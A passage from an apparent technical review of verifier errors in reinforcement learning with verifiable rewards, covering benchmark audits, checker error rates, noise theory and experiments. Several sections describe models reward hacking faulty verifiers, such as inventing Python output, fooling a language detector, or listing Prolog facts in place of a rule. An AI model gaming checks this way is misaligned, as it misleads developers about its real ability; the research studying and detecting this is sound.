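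Adding these six tasks raises the Reasoning Gym count from 13 to 19, or 18% of the suite. The six are not equally serious. One requires the model to decode a Caesar cipher without being given the shift, the number of places every letter moves along the alphabet. Strictly, every shift produces a possible answer, but usually only one produces readable English.

### What the counts can support

The audit isn't a fair comparison of the three suites, because Sileo and colleagues corrected Reasoning Core repeatedly during development, until their final reviews found no further material defects, and then searched finished versions of two rival suites. They report finding faults in their own early tasks but give no number comparable to the 13 and the nine. They also acknowledge that the external audits were neither independent nor blinded, and they reject any ranking based on them.

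The evidence for the individual defects is much stronger, because the paper describes each one and identifies the exact version of the code (commit 49b0713 for Reasoning Gym and d8c527f for SynLogic). Any programmer can check the claims, including the one that Python converts the text "False" to true.

It is unknown whether the maintainers have since fixed these 22 tasks. A repaired scorer could lower a model's result without any change in the model, so anyone comparing scores should record which version of a suite produced them.

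### Fuzzing a verifier before training

*Fuzzing* is a way to find software bugs by feeding a program large numbers of unusual inputs. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (Ray, 2026) fuzzes three kinds of verifier. The first checks final answers to arithmetic problems. The second checks tool calls, in which a model requests an action, such as sending an email, by writing the tool's name and settings in JSON, a structured text format. The third runs short Python functions.

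For each kind, Ray wrote a buggy verifier and a strict one, generated faulty replies, and compared the two verdicts. Ray listed short, practical mistakes and deliberately built them into the code, so the experiment measures how much damage such mistakes do, not how often developers make them.

| Verifier | Examples of the deliberate bugs | Wrong replies per run | False-positive rate, buggy | False-positive rate, strict |
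|---|---|---|---|---|
| Math | takes the first number anywhere in the reply | 120 | 0.832 | 0 |
| JSON tool calls | checks that required fields exist but not their values | 500 | 0.869 | 0 |
| Code | runs only the visible tests, or accepts printed text as a result | 100 | 0.557 | 0 |

The rates are averages over ten runs with different random seeds. They depend heavily on which faulty replies Ray chose to generate. A buggy verifier that accepts 87% of replies designed to fool it might accept far fewer of the mistakes that a model makes naturally. The strict verifiers' rates are zero partly because these verifiers check for the same list of mistakes. Ray treats them only as a working substitute for correctness and notes that they might fail on other replies.

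The experiment is more informative about which repairs help. Ray added the strict checks one at a time and counted the wrong replies that still passed. For JSON, the count fell from 437 of 500 to 374 when the verifier checked the tool's name, and to 187 when it also checked the settings. Rejecting extra fields, duplicate fields and surrounding text removed the rest. For math, requiring a label on the final answer cut the count from 100 of 120 to 28. A check for contradictory answers then removed none of the 28, and a tighter numerical tolerance removed all of them. These figures depend on the order of the checks, since the contradiction check might have caught some replies if Ray had added it first.

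Ray also tested how quickly a blind search could find a wrong reply that the buggy verifier accepts. The search succeeded within two attempts in 94 of 100 math trials and 98 of 100 JSON trials. But it drew from a fixed pool of templates, many of which contained an exploit. A language model would have to produce such a reply by itself.

A smaller test used existing software. Math-Verify, an open-source library for checking mathematical answers, accepted 10 of 60 wrong replies. All ten mentioned the right number without marking it as the final answer, so they were wrong only by Ray's stricter rule. Another checker, built on SymPy, required a marked answer and rejected all 60 wrong replies while accepting all 40 correct ones. It might have rejected some correct replies if their formats had been more varied.

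In the JSON part of this test, the open-source validator jsonschema accepted none of 80 wrong replies, but it had failed to parse any of them. The result therefore does not show whether it would catch a well-formed request with the wrong settings.

### Audits of mathematical answer checkers

Many environments and benchmarks use a general program to check whether two mathematical expressions are equal. *Where the Verifier Fails* (Xin, 2026) tested four configurations of such checkers, using 43 rules to rewrite 4,990 correct answers. Of these answers, 2,000 were synthetic and the rest came from mathematics datasets. Most of the rules preserve the answer's meaning, for example by writing 1/2 as 0.5 or adding a space. Rejecting one of these rewrites is always a false negative, so no one needs to grade the results by hand.

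| Configuration | Rewrites tested | Accepted | Accepted, without synthetic answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text normalizer from DeepSeek-Math | 28,570 | 95.2% | 87.8% |
| Three-step check with SymPy | 31,266 | 87.3% | 88.3% |
| Math-Verify, LaTeX mode | 31,266 | 79.9% | 84.1% |
| Math-Verify, plain-expression mode | 22,953 | 53.8% | 57.5% |

Models usually write formulas in LaTeX, which is Math-Verify's default mode. Xin describes the spread from 53.8% to 95.2% as a result on identical inputs, but the inputs differed because Xin scored each configuration only on the forms it is supposed to handle. Removing the synthetic answers also reverses the order of the top two. The table is good evidence that the choice of checker matters a great deal, but weaker evidence about which is best.

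Most of the failures had trivial causes. In LaTeX mode, 93.0% of Math-Verify's rejections came from spaces, line breaks and punctuation. For example, it accepted the fraction 1/2 but rejected the same fraction followed by a period. A developer could fix much of this by cleaning the text before comparing answers, without improving the algebra.

The SymPy checker, by contrast, gave no verdict on 12.7% of the rewrites, mostly because it could not parse them, and accepted all the others. A model normally gets no reward whether the checker rejects its answer or gives no verdict, but here the developer needs to improve the parser rather than the comparison.

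Xin also used rules that change an answer's meaning, such as adding 1 to a whole number. Three of the configurations rejected all of these wrong answers. The SymPy checker rejected them when the correct answer was below 10,000 and accepted every one from 10,000 up. It allows a relative error of 0.01%, which is 1 at 10,000. Its false-positive rate over all 1,287 cases was 16.0%, an average of 0% below 10,000 and 100% from 10,000 up.

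These rates describe Xin's rewrites, and real models don't produce the various forms equally often. A checker that rejects 46% of the rewrites might reject very few answers from a model that always writes plain whole numbers. *Checking the Checkers* collects several rates measured on real replies. On mathematics, Huang and colleagues found that rule-based checkers accepted between 86% and 93% of correct answers, a false-negative rate ρ− of 7% to 14%. At least 99% of the answers the checkers accepted were correct. On general science questions, the checkers accepted only 35% to 58% of correct answers. Cai and colleagues measured a ρ− of 10.4% on MATH-500, with no false positives.

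The survey also cites *TinyV*, a project on false negatives, which found that 38.5% of 226,000 rejected responses were correct. This figure is a share of the rejected responses, whereas ρ− is a share of the correct ones. If a model answers 80 problems in 100 correctly and ρ− is 14%, the checker rejects about 11 correct answers and 20 wrong ones. About 36% of its rejections are then mistaken, even though it accepts 86% of the correct answers.

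Tests of computer programs tend to make the opposite error, accepting wrong programs because the list of tests is too short to catch their mistakes. The survey reports that expanding the tests in HumanEval, a popular programming benchmark, 80-fold lowered measured success rates by up to 28.9%.

### How errors change a score

Verifier errors change a test score by the same formula as the accuracy that RLVE's difficulty rule observes. For a model with true accuracy p, the measured accuracy is

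m = p(1 − ρ−) + (1 − p)ρ+ = ρ+ + (1 − ρ+ − ρ−)p

The second form is a straight line in p with slope 1 − ρ+ − ρ−, starting at ρ+ for a model that is always wrong. If the verifier has the same error rates on two models, and those rates add up to less than 1, the better model still scores higher on average, but the gap shrinks. With ρ+ = 0 and ρ− = 15% for both, true accuracies of 60% and 55% become 51% and 46.75%.

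The order can reverse if the verifier treats the models differently.

| Model | True accuracy | ρ− | ρ+ | Measured accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 15% | 0 | 0.85 × 60% = 51.0% |
| B | 55% | 2% | 0 | 0.98 × 55% = 53.9% |

Model A is 5 points better but appears almost 3 points worse. The measured order reverses once A's false-negative rate exceeds about 10%. A small difference in style could cause this, for instance if A ended 15% of its answers with a period and the checker rejected them all. In SynLogic's Minesweeper task, A might lose more points because it finds mines that the reference answer omits.

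A researcher who knows the error rates can recover the true accuracy by solving the equation for p:

p = (m − ρ+) / (1 − ρ+ − ρ−)

For model A this gives 0.51/0.85 = 60%. But the rates have to be measured for each model, and small samples make the estimates uncertain. If a researcher checks 100 of A's correct answers by hand and finds that the verifier rejected 15, the 95% range for ρ− is about 8% to 22%, so the corrected accuracy could be from 55% to 65%. That range is too wide to separate A from B. Repairing the verifier and rescoring the stored answers would compare the models more directly.

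A defect in one task affects the average of a large suite much less than that of a small category. If a scorer accepts every answer on a task where a model would otherwise have scored s percent, it raises the model's average over N tasks by (100 − s)/N points. The increase is at most 0.95 points in a suite of 105 tasks and 20 points in a category of five. On a yes-or-no task such as Reasoning Gym's Game of Life, a model that guessed would score about 50% with a working scorer, so the broken one would add about 0.5 points to the suite average and 10 to the category average.

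A single faulty task usually has little effect on the overall average, but it can undermine a claim about one category. If each of the 13 defective Reasoning Gym tasks shifted its own score by the full 100 points in the same direction, the overall average would change by 12.4 points. The real effect is almost certainly much smaller, because many of the faults affect only some instances and they push scores in both directions, but they can still distort comparisons between categories.

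### What audits can miss

An audit covers only the settings that somebody tried. Sileo and colleagues sampled problems at the two lowest difficulty levels, where some faults don't appear. Suppose a multiplication environment has the same 0.01% tolerance as the SymPy checker in Xin's test. Its verifier would accept an answer that was off by one whenever the correct product was at least 10,000. That includes every product of two three-digit numbers but no product of two two-digit numbers, so an auditor who tested only two-digit problems would miss the fault.

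Options that are off by default can also contain defects. SynLogic's puzzle about liars has an extended mode that gives "at least one person lies" as the negation of "at least one person tells the truth". Both statements are true if one person is honest and another lies, so neither is the negation of the other. Sileo and colleagues noticed this fault but didn't include it among the nine they counted, because the default mode appears correct.

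Rare faults are easy to miss by sampling. If a defect affects 1% of instances, a random sample of 20 has an 82% chance of missing it. Reading the code helps, but only if the reader notices the mistake. Even extensive human review can miss faults. *Veritas* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2026), which presents a system that generates verifiers for AI agents, reports that 93 developers screened 1,699 software engineering tasks, and 500 of those that passed became the benchmark SWE-bench Verified. A year later, 26 of the 500 still had tests that accepted wrong patches. These tasks were collected rather than generated, but reviewers of generated tasks are no less fallible.

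Zhang and colleagues test the official verifiers on answers of known correctness before using their verdicts. Depending on the benchmark, they check whether the verifier accepts the reference solution, whether it accepts some answers and rejects others, and whether repeated runs agree. Requiring it to reject some answers would catch the Game of Life scorer. They also delete one test from the verifier and see whether the verdict changes for any of their sample answers. If none changes, the samples were too weak to show whether that test worked. To show whether a Sudoku verifier checks the clues, for example, the samples would have to include an otherwise valid grid that doesn't match them.

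A harder problem is that the answers available before training may not resemble those a model produces later. Suppose an untrained model gives a kind of wrong answer that the verifier accepts once in 10,000 replies. An audit of 1,000 replies has about a 90% chance of missing it. Even if the model's behavior never changed, a training run with a million rollouts would contain about 100 examples, and each would be rewarded.

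*Checking the Checkers* notes that almost all published error rates come from fixed sets of outputs, and suggests they may understate how often training leads to exploitable false positives. No experiment has measured this directly during reinforcement learning. In the nearest evidence, a language model judged answers without a reference answer, and the share of wrong answers it accepted rose from 32% to 83% as the model writing them became stronger. This result may not carry over to generated puzzles, because a plausible argument can't change the output of a program that checks a Sudoku grid. The survey recommends measuring false positive and false negative rates on the trained model's own replies at the start and end of training.

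## Theory and controlled experiments on wrong rewards

An audit can measure how often a verifier errs, but not how those errors affect a model trained on its rewards. To measure that effect, researchers take a task with a reliable verifier, inject errors of a known kind, and compare the resulting model with one trained on correct rewards. For random errors, a short calculation predicts much of what they find.

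### The signal that survives random errors

Let r* be the reward a response deserves, 1 if it is correct and 0 if it is wrong, and let r be the reward the verifier gives. A correct response earns 1 − ρ− on average and a wrong one earns ρ+, so

E[r | r*] = ρ+ + (1 − ρ+ − ρ−) r*

The first term, ρ+, is the same for every response, so it disappears when GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward. The average rewards of correct and wrong responses then differ by

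J = 1 − ρ+ − ρ−

Youden's index, J, is the share of correct answers a verifier accepts minus the share of wrong answers it accepts. A perfect verifier has J = 1. If a verifier accepts 90% of correct answers and 30% of wrong ones, J is 0.6, and training still favors correct answers. At J = 0, the verifier accepts both kinds equally often, so the reward carries no information about correctness. When J is negative, the verifier accepts wrong answers at a higher rate than correct ones, and training makes the model worse.

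A single error can still do harm. In the earlier example of eight rollouts with two correct, one false positive raised a wrong answer's advantage from −0.58 to about +1.29, the same as that of the correct answers. But random errors affect different wrong answers each time, and the other five wrong answers get −0.77. The six wrong answers therefore average −0.43, which is 1.72 below the correct ones, compared with a gap of 2.31 when all rewards are correct.

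The gap has shrunk to 74% of its original size, although J is 5/6, or 83%. The difference comes from dividing by the standard deviation, which the error also changes. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, show that in a large group the gap between the average advantages of correct and wrong answers is

gap = J / √(m(1 − m))

where m is the share of responses that the verifier accepts. If the model's true accuracy is p, then m = ρ+ + Jp. The table applies this formula to three verifiers that all have J = 0.6.

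| True accuracy | No errors | ρ+ = 0.4, ρ− = 0 | ρ+ = 0, ρ− = 0.4 | ρ+ = ρ− = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3.33 | 1.20 | 2.53 | 1.37 |
| 50% | 2.00 | 1.31 | 1.31 | 1.20 |
| 90% | 3.33 | 2.53 | 1.20 | 1.37 |

Verifiers with the same J can therefore leave very different amounts of signal. False positives reduce this signal more on problems the model usually gets wrong, and false negatives reduce it more on problems the model usually gets right.

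Rad and colleagues turn the gap into an equation for learning. If w is the probability of a wrong answer and η sets the speed of training, then

dw/dt = −η × gap × w²(1 − w)²

The sign of the right-hand side depends only on J. If J is positive, w falls toward zero however noisy the verifier is, and if J is negative, w rises toward one. At J = 0, w changes only by chance drift. Rad and colleagues conclude that when J is positive, random errors affect the rate of learning but not its final result.

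According to their analysis, the model's error rate eventually shrinks in proportion to 1/t² if the verifier makes no false negatives, but only in proportion to 1/t if it makes some. With false negatives, cutting the error rate to a tenth therefore takes ten times as long, rather than about three. Few training runs continue for that long, so in practice a slower rate can look like a worse result.

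Rad and colleagues tested the theory by training Qwen2.5-3B to write Python programs. Accuracy rose when J was positive and fell when it was negative. *Checking the Checkers* reports that at J = 0.3 their model scored 16.0 when most reward errors were false negatives and 14.6 when most were false positives, compared with 20.8 with correct rewards. The higher score with false negatives fits the table, since this model got most problems wrong, but the 1.4-point difference is small.

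The theory also leaves out the *KL penalty*, a common addition to training that grows as the model's outputs move away from those of the starting model. El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues (2025), in *Noise-corrected GRPO*, prove that with this penalty, random errors always lower the accuracy at which training settles. In their analysis, that accuracy p satisfies

p = 1 / (1 + ((1 − p₀)/p₀) × exp(−J / (β√(m(1 − m)))))

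where p₀ is the starting accuracy and β is the strength of the penalty. For a model that starts at 20% with β = 1, the formula gives about 68% with correct rewards and 45% with ρ+ = ρ− = 0.2. With β = 0.1, both figures exceed 99.9%. The proof therefore guarantees a loss but not a large one, and how much accuracy random errors cost is a question for experiments.

### Experiments with random flips

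Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025) report the best-known example of tolerance to wrong rewards in *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on 57,000 math problems with PPO, which compares each reward with a second network's prediction instead of a group mean. They flipped the rewards of all rollouts for a random 40% of questions, which gives J = 0.2. Accuracy on MATH-500 still rose from about 5% to a peak of 72.02%, compared with 75.85% with correct rewards. Training failed only when they flipped the rewards for half of the questions, which gives J = 0.

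Another experiment in the same paper weakens this evidence. Lv and colleagues rewarded the model for phrases such as "First I need to" and never checked an answer. Accuracy peaked at 70.21% before declining. Most of the rise on MATH-500 therefore required no information about which answers were correct, so the benchmark is a poor test of how much harm wrong rewards do. Lv and colleagues suggest that the model had acquired the necessary reasoning before reinforcement learning began. Wu and colleagues found that Qwen2.5 models had also memorized part of the benchmark.

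Llama-3.1-8B tolerated much less noise. *Checking the Checkers* reports that the model collapsed when Lv and colleagues flipped the rewards for 30% of questions. At that rate J is 0.4, so the theory predicts slow learning rather than collapse. Lv and colleagues attribute the difference to the model's weaker reasoning, and the model did poorly even with correct rewards. The theory can also fail in the other direction. The random rewards in *Spurious Rewards* have J = 0, yet they raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score. J describes only the information that rewards carry about correctness, and a model's score can change for other reasons.

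It also matters whether an error affects one response or the whole group. Lv and colleagues flipped the rewards for whole questions because they thought that flipping single responses would only slow training. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) compared both and found the opposite. They trained models on short Python problems with three tests each and flipped 10% of the test results in four ways. The table shows the best average reward on 90 validation problems, graded without errors.

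| What each error flips | Qwen3 8B | GLM4 9B |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.900 | 0.905 |
| Every result for every response to a problem | 0.891 | 0.900 |
| One test, for every response to a problem | 0.893 | 0.891 |
| Every test, for one response | 0.864 | 0.866 |
| One test, for one response | 0.854 | 0.875 |

Flipping every reward in a group reverses the sign of each advantage without changing its size. If this happens with probability f, the average advantage is (1 − f) − f = 1 − 2f times the correct one. When f is 10%, the average advantage is 80% of the correct one and has the same sign.

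Errors in single responses leave about as much average signal, so something else must cause the extra harm. One likely cause is groups in which all responses deserve the same reward. GRPO learns nothing from such a group if the rewards are all correct or all flipped, because they are equal either way. But if each of eight responses independently has a 10% chance of getting the wrong reward, there is a 57% chance that the rewards will differ. If the verifier rejects one of eight correct responses, that response gets an advantage of −2.65 despite being correct. Groups with only correct responses become more common as the model improves.

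Plesner and colleagues ran most of these settings only once or twice, so the sizes of the differences are uncertain. They ran Qwen3 8B three to six times at each rate of whole-group flips. The average late in training was within 1 point of the clean result at rates up to 20%, about 2 points lower at 30%, and much lower at 40% and above. But the 95% interval at 20% runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8, so "good enough" means that they saw no large loss but did not rule one out.

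El Mansouri and colleagues found much larger losses in some models. *Checking the Checkers* reports that independent flips lowered scores in their experiments by 0.2 to 30.7 points. They used a KL penalty and a fixed number of passes through the data, but left out clipping, the usual limit on how far one step may change the model. When they restored clipping in a short test, the score with noisy rewards rose by about 6 points. Differences in training settings therefore explain part of the disagreement over random errors.

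A wrong answer key gives the same wrong reward every time, whereas in Plesner and colleagues' experiments a problem with flipped rewards in one pass usually had correct rewards in the next. Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, replaced correct answers with wrong ones that the model had produced. For such a problem, the verifier rejects every correct answer and accepts a wrong one that the model is fairly likely to give, so ρ− is 100% and J equals −ρ+, which is below zero.

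According to *Checking the Checkers*, the average loss over five mathematics benchmarks grew from 1.5 points with 10% wrong answer keys to 9.8 points with only wrong keys. Zhu and Kang attribute an earlier finding of robustness mainly to correct answers that remained in a supposedly wrong dataset. Their result is compatible with the tolerance that Plesner and colleagues report, because a repeated wrong key trains the model toward one error, while resampled reward flips mostly cancel out.

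### Systematic errors in Reasoning Gym arithmetic

In all these experiments, the model can do little to make a reward error more likely. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, studied what happens when it can, using a Reasoning Gym task with sums of three to six decimal numbers, such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. Because a program computes the exact answer, they could add any error to the training reward and still track true accuracy.

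They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B with DAPO, a variant of GRPO, for up to 500 steps, sampling four rollouts for each of 64 new problems per step. They chose the difficulty so that the models started at about 20% accuracy and reached about 90% when trained with correct rewards. The table shows pass@1 accuracy (%) on 500 new problems after training.

| Error in the training verifier | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
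|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6 | 93.5 |
| Accepts 20% of wrong answers at random | 84.0 | 89.7 |
| Accepts 50% of wrong answers at random | 82.2 | 87.4 |
| Rejects 20% of correct answers at random | 85.3 | 89.2 |
| Rejects 50% of correct answers at random | 84.1 | 80.0 |
| Rejects correct answers that use a common formula mark | 85.2 | 93.0 |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the correct value | 69.2 | 54.3 |
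| Accepts any response containing "Certainly" | 64.3 | 54.3 |
| Accepts any response containing "python" | 0.6 | 2.0 |

Random errors lowered Qwen's score by at most 3.4 points, and Egashira and colleagues describe their effect as a delay. That description fits OLMo less well, because randomly rejecting half of its correct answers lowered its score by 13.5 points. Longer training might or might not have recovered the loss.

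Systematic false negatives did little harm, because the models learned to avoid them. When the verifier rejected correct answers containing the LaTeX code that starts a displayed formula, the models stopped using that code and lost less than a point. Egashira and colleagues also tried an extreme case in which the verifier rejected every response in English. At the start, ρ− was close to 100% and the models got almost no reward. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, while OLMo learned to insert repetitive words that misled the language detector. Both then improved at arithmetic, although J had been close to zero.

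Systematic false positives did far more damage, in one of two ways. With a tolerance of 10%, true accuracy rose at first and then plateaued. By about step 50, the verifier was accepting nearly every response, so the rewards in each group were equal and gave GRPO no learning signal. The "Certainly" trigger also led to a plateau. Qwen learned to open with "Certainly!" and then did mostly correct arithmetic, but its accuracy stopped improving at 64.3%.

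With the "python" trigger, accuracy collapsed. The models wrote Python code for the sum instead of just adding the word to a normal solution. They had no way to run the code, so they invented its output. In the example Egashira and colleagues print, the correct answer is 79.637 and the model gives −33.054. Each such response got full reward, so training replaced the arithmetic with made-up results.

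### Which triggers a model exploits

To explain why one word caused a plateau and another a collapse, Egashira and colleagues define a trigger's *conditional advantage*, which measures whether the behavior that comes with the trigger tends to help or hurt the model. They compute each response's advantage from the correct rewards, then average these advantages over the responses that contain the trigger. In a group of eight rollouts with two correct, a trigger that appears only in the correct ones has a conditional advantage of +1.73, and one that appears only in wrong ones has −0.58.

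They then chose about 60 three-token phrases that OLMo already used in 5% to 15% of its responses, and trained a separate model with each phrase as the trigger. Two properties of the phrase, both measured before training, largely predicted the outcome. The table shows one example of each combination.

| Trigger | Initial frequency | Conditional advantage | Final true reward | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
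| "to the result" | 12.1% | +0.27 | 0.68 | plateau |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | +0.21 | 0.72 | plateau |
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 0.02 | collapse |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 0.89 | not exploited |

Phrases with a positive conditional advantage led to a plateau even if they were fairly rare, because they became more common as the model learned to solve the problems correctly. Phrases with a negative conditional advantage caused a collapse if they were common at the start. With "reason step by", the model ended up repeating the prompt instead of answering. If a phrase with a negative advantage was rare, like "let me verify", the model learned to solve the problems without it, and the fault in the verifier had almost no effect.

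*Checking the Checkers* summarizes this rule as frequency times conditional advantage. Egashira and colleagues don't give this product, and it wouldn't rank their four examples by final reward. "Let me verify" has the highest final reward of the four, but its product lies between those of "reason step by" and "add the first". The rule was observed across many runs on one task rather than derived, and it provides little information about phrases outside the 5% to 15% range.

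The result depended on how often the exploit was rewarded and on which model was trained. When a response containing "python" earned the false reward only half the time, the model never exploited it, probably because correct answers soon earned reward more reliably than the exploit did. At 80%, training was much slower but no longer collapsed completely. An instruction-tuned model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, never wrote "python", so the same faulty verifier did not harm its training.

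The overall error rate did not predict these results. Egashira and colleagues cut the tolerance in half by accepting wrong answers only if they were too high, or only if they were too low. This verifier accepted fewer wrong answers at the start than the original, but it led to worse models, especially with OLMo. This is probably because a one-sided tolerance teaches the model to aim too high or too low, while errors on both sides still center on the right answer.

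These patterns held with other algorithms, over three random seeds, and for a model with 32 billion parameters. The main limits are that all the runs used one kind of arithmetic and that a person designed each error. In real environments, faults interact, and nobody knows in advance which property of a response will trigger one.

When Egashira and colleagues used a correct verifier at every tenth step, the plateaus mostly disappeared. To prevent the "python" collapse, they had to use it at every second step. Even then, the models usually kept producing the trigger and learned to combine it with correct reasoning.

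### A verifier that accepts everything

A higher false-positive rate isn't always worse for training. Reasoning Gym's faulty Game of Life scorer gives every non-empty reply the same reward, so training on the task with GRPO wastes computing time but doesn't teach the model anything wrong. If the setup includes a separate format reward, the model learns only the format.

In a test, the same scorer is far more harmful, because it gives a perfect score to a model that may be unable to do the task. Training subtracts the group mean, which removes any error common to all responses, but an evaluation has no such step. By contrast, the "python" trigger barely changes the untrained model's score, because that model rarely sets it off, but it ruins training. A developer therefore can't judge a verifier's effect on training by how much it distorts a test score.

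### Correcting for known error rates

A developer who knows how often a verifier errs may be able to adjust the rewards instead of repairing the verifier. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proposes two ways to do this. Both assume that the errors are random and that J is positive.

The *backward correction* applies the formula for correcting a measured accuracy to each reward r:

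r̂ = (r − ρ+) / (1 − ρ+ − ρ−)

With ρ+ = 0.1 and ρ− = 0.2, J is 0.7. An accepted response gets a reward of 0.9/0.7, or about 1.29, and a rejected one gets −0.1/0.7, or about −0.14. The verifier accepts a correct response 80% of the time, so a correct response averages 0.8 × 1.29 − 0.2 × 0.14 = 1. It accepts a wrong response 10% of the time, so a wrong response averages 0.1 × 1.29 − 0.9 × 0.14 = 0. The corrected rewards are right on average, but the method requires knowing both error rates. Dividing by J also makes the rewards very noisy when J is near zero.

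The *forward correction* requires only ρ−. It weights the update for each accepted response by ρ− and for each rejected one by ρ− − 1. In the same example, these weights are 0.2 and −0.8, so the average weight is 0.8 × 0.2 − 0.2 × 0.8 = 0 for a correct response and 0.1 × 0.2 − 0.9 × 0.8 = −0.7, or −J, for a wrong one. The model therefore learns only by making wrong answers less likely, which makes correct ones more likely. The value of ρ+ affects the size of the average step but not its direction.

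Neither method works if the trainer puts the corrected values into GRPO's usual formula. Subtracting a constant from every reward and dividing by another constant leaves the advantages unchanged, so if three of eight responses in a group are accepted, each of the three still gets an advantage of +1.29. Cai and colleagues avoid this by using the corrected values directly as the weights for the update.

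To estimate ρ− during training, they send a random sample of rejected responses to a small language model, count how many it labels correct, and scale up the count. The estimate therefore depends on that model's labels. They also assume that every response the first verifier accepts is correct, which is reasonable for strict mathematical checkers but not for many others.

*Checking the Checkers* reports that the forward correction raised accuracy from 20.4% to 31.2% when injected false negatives depended on the answer's format. The gains were 1.2 to 2.8 points with the errors of a real rule-based verifier. El Mansouri and colleagues use a similar correction with both error rates, and report gains of up to 6.7 points on mathematics and 1.5 on code with learned reward models. The forward correction failed on Zhu and Kang's wrong answer keys, even with the true error rates.

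The corrections are also unlikely to stop a model from exploiting a false positive, although nobody seems to have tested this. If ρ− is 0, the forward correction gives accepted responses a weight of 0 and rejected ones a weight of −1. Ordinary wrong answers would lose probability directly, but a response with the "python" trigger never would, so the exploit could still spread. Once it has spread, the error rates the developer measured before training no longer apply. Xin notes that a correction takes error rates as input, while the effect of a systematic error depends on its shape.

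### When reward rises and correctness falls

*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, September 2026) analyzes the exploitable case mathematically. It assumes a fixed verifier that accepts every correct response and some wrong ones. It also idealizes training as a smooth process that always follows the exact direction in which average reward rises fastest.

Let a be the share of responses that the verifier accepts and h the share of accepted responses that are wrong. The model's true accuracy is then a(1 − h). Training can only raise a, but nothing prevents h from rising too. If a goes from 50% to 60% while h goes from 20% to 40%, the reward improves by 10 points and true accuracy falls from 40% to 36%. In general, accuracy falls whenever

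a × (rate of change of h) > (1 − h) × (rate of change of a)

The left side is the accuracy lost because a larger share of accepted responses are wrong, and the right side is the accuracy gained because the verifier accepts more responses.

Two effects determine whether h grows. Moya and colleagues call the first *hack bias*. Training reinforces accepted errors in proportion to their share of the accepted responses, and this effect never favors correct answers.

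The other effect, *correctness-to-hack leakage*, can be positive or negative. It is positive if the changes that make correct responses more likely than rejected ones also make accepted errors more likely than correct responses. With a 10% tolerance, for example, a model that gets better at rough estimates might increase its near misses faster than its exact sums. Negative leakage opposes hack bias and can outweigh it. The share of accepted errors grows exactly when the sum of the two effects is positive. Because both effects depend on the model's current state, this share can fall early in training and rise later.

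Moya and colleagues prove that training logs alone can't be used to detect whether a verifier is accepting wrong responses, even if the logs contain every prompt, response, reward and gradient. Suppose that every accepted response is correct in one world, and some are wrong in another. If the verifier gives the same rewards in both, training proceeds identically and produces the same logs. An alarm based only on the logs would therefore go off equally often in both worlds.

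By the same argument, no method can reliably identify the wrong responses among the accepted ones, even if the developer knows that some exist. An adjustment based on the logs also can't guarantee fewer accepted errors without risking correct responses, because the rewards would be the same if the correct accepted responses were wrong and the wrong ones were correct. This includes a KL penalty, which limits how far the model moves but contains no information about correctness.

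These proofs apply only when the verifier is the sole source of information about correctness. A person who knows the rules of the task can get more information by reading the responses. They would recognize at once that a model was inventing the output of Python code, for example, even if the reward curve looked healthy. Developers therefore can't rely on reward curves and other statistics derived from the same verifier.

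Moya and colleagues therefore add *audits*, which reveal whether particular accepted responses are correct. Their correction uses these labels to push the model away from accepted errors and toward correct responses, and it works if this push is stronger than that of the faulty reward. They report that the correction reversed a decline in correctness in a language model whose reward was rising, even though they audited only some of the responses.

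Auditing accepted responses to generated problems takes relatively little work if someone can write a second, independent verifier or check a short answer by hand. If 5% of accepted responses are wrong, a random sample of 59 has a 95% chance of including at least one wrong response. If only 1% are wrong, the same chance requires a sample of about 300. The developer also has to repeat the audit during training, because the share of accepted responses that are wrong can grow after an audit finds no errors.

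## What models learn from verifiers with natural flaws

Egashira and colleagues designed every error they injected, so their experiments can't show what happens with the flaws real verifiers contain. Two studies from 2026 trained models using verifiers with such flaws and reached nearly opposite results. In one, the model learned to bypass the task. In the other, faulty tests raised the training reward but had little measurable effect on what the model learned.

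### Rules and lists

*LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (Helff, Delfosse and colleagues, 2026) used logic puzzles from SLR-Bench, a benchmark built with the generator described in *SLR* (2025). Each puzzle lists some trains and their cars, and labels every train eastbound or westbound. The model has to write a minimal rule that explains the labels in Prolog, a logic programming language, and the verifier runs it.

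A puzzle consists of background facts B, positive examples E⁺ (the eastbound trains) and negative examples E⁻ (the westbound ones). An answer H passes if B and H together imply that every train in E⁺ is eastbound and that no train in E⁻ is. The verifier doesn't compare H with a stored rule, because the same rule can be written in many ways. But this condition only checks the labels, so H doesn't have to be a general rule.

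A puzzle with four trains of one car each is enough to show the problem.

| Train | Car | Color | Load | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| train0 | car0 | red | coal | east |
| train1 | car1 | blue | coal | west |
| train2 | car2 | red | grain | east |
| train3 | car3 | blue | grain | west |

The intended answer is that a train is eastbound if it has a red car. In Prolog, this is

```
eastbound(T) :- has_car(T, C), car_color(C, red).
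```

A model can also simply list the eastbound trains:

```
eastbound(train0).
eastbound(train2).
```

Prolog treats anything it can't derive as false, so the list doesn't need to include the westbound trains. Both answers label all four trains correctly and get full reward. The list is a false positive because it contains no pattern that could be used to classify a fifth train.

Helff and colleagues also found lists written as rules. In this puzzle, an example would be "a train is eastbound if it has car0 or car2", which still identifies the trains by naming their cars.

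### Isomorphic perturbation testing

To detect these lists, Helff and colleagues check each answer twice, a method they call *isomorphic perturbation testing*. The verifier first runs the model's answer on the original puzzle. A program then renames every train and car but leaves the colors, loads, labels and connections between trains and cars unchanged. In the example, train0 to train3 become t1 to t4, and car0 to car3 become c1 to c4. The verifier then runs the same answer, unchanged, on the renamed puzzle.

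| Answer | Original puzzle | Renamed puzzle | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| It has a red car | passes | passes | rule |
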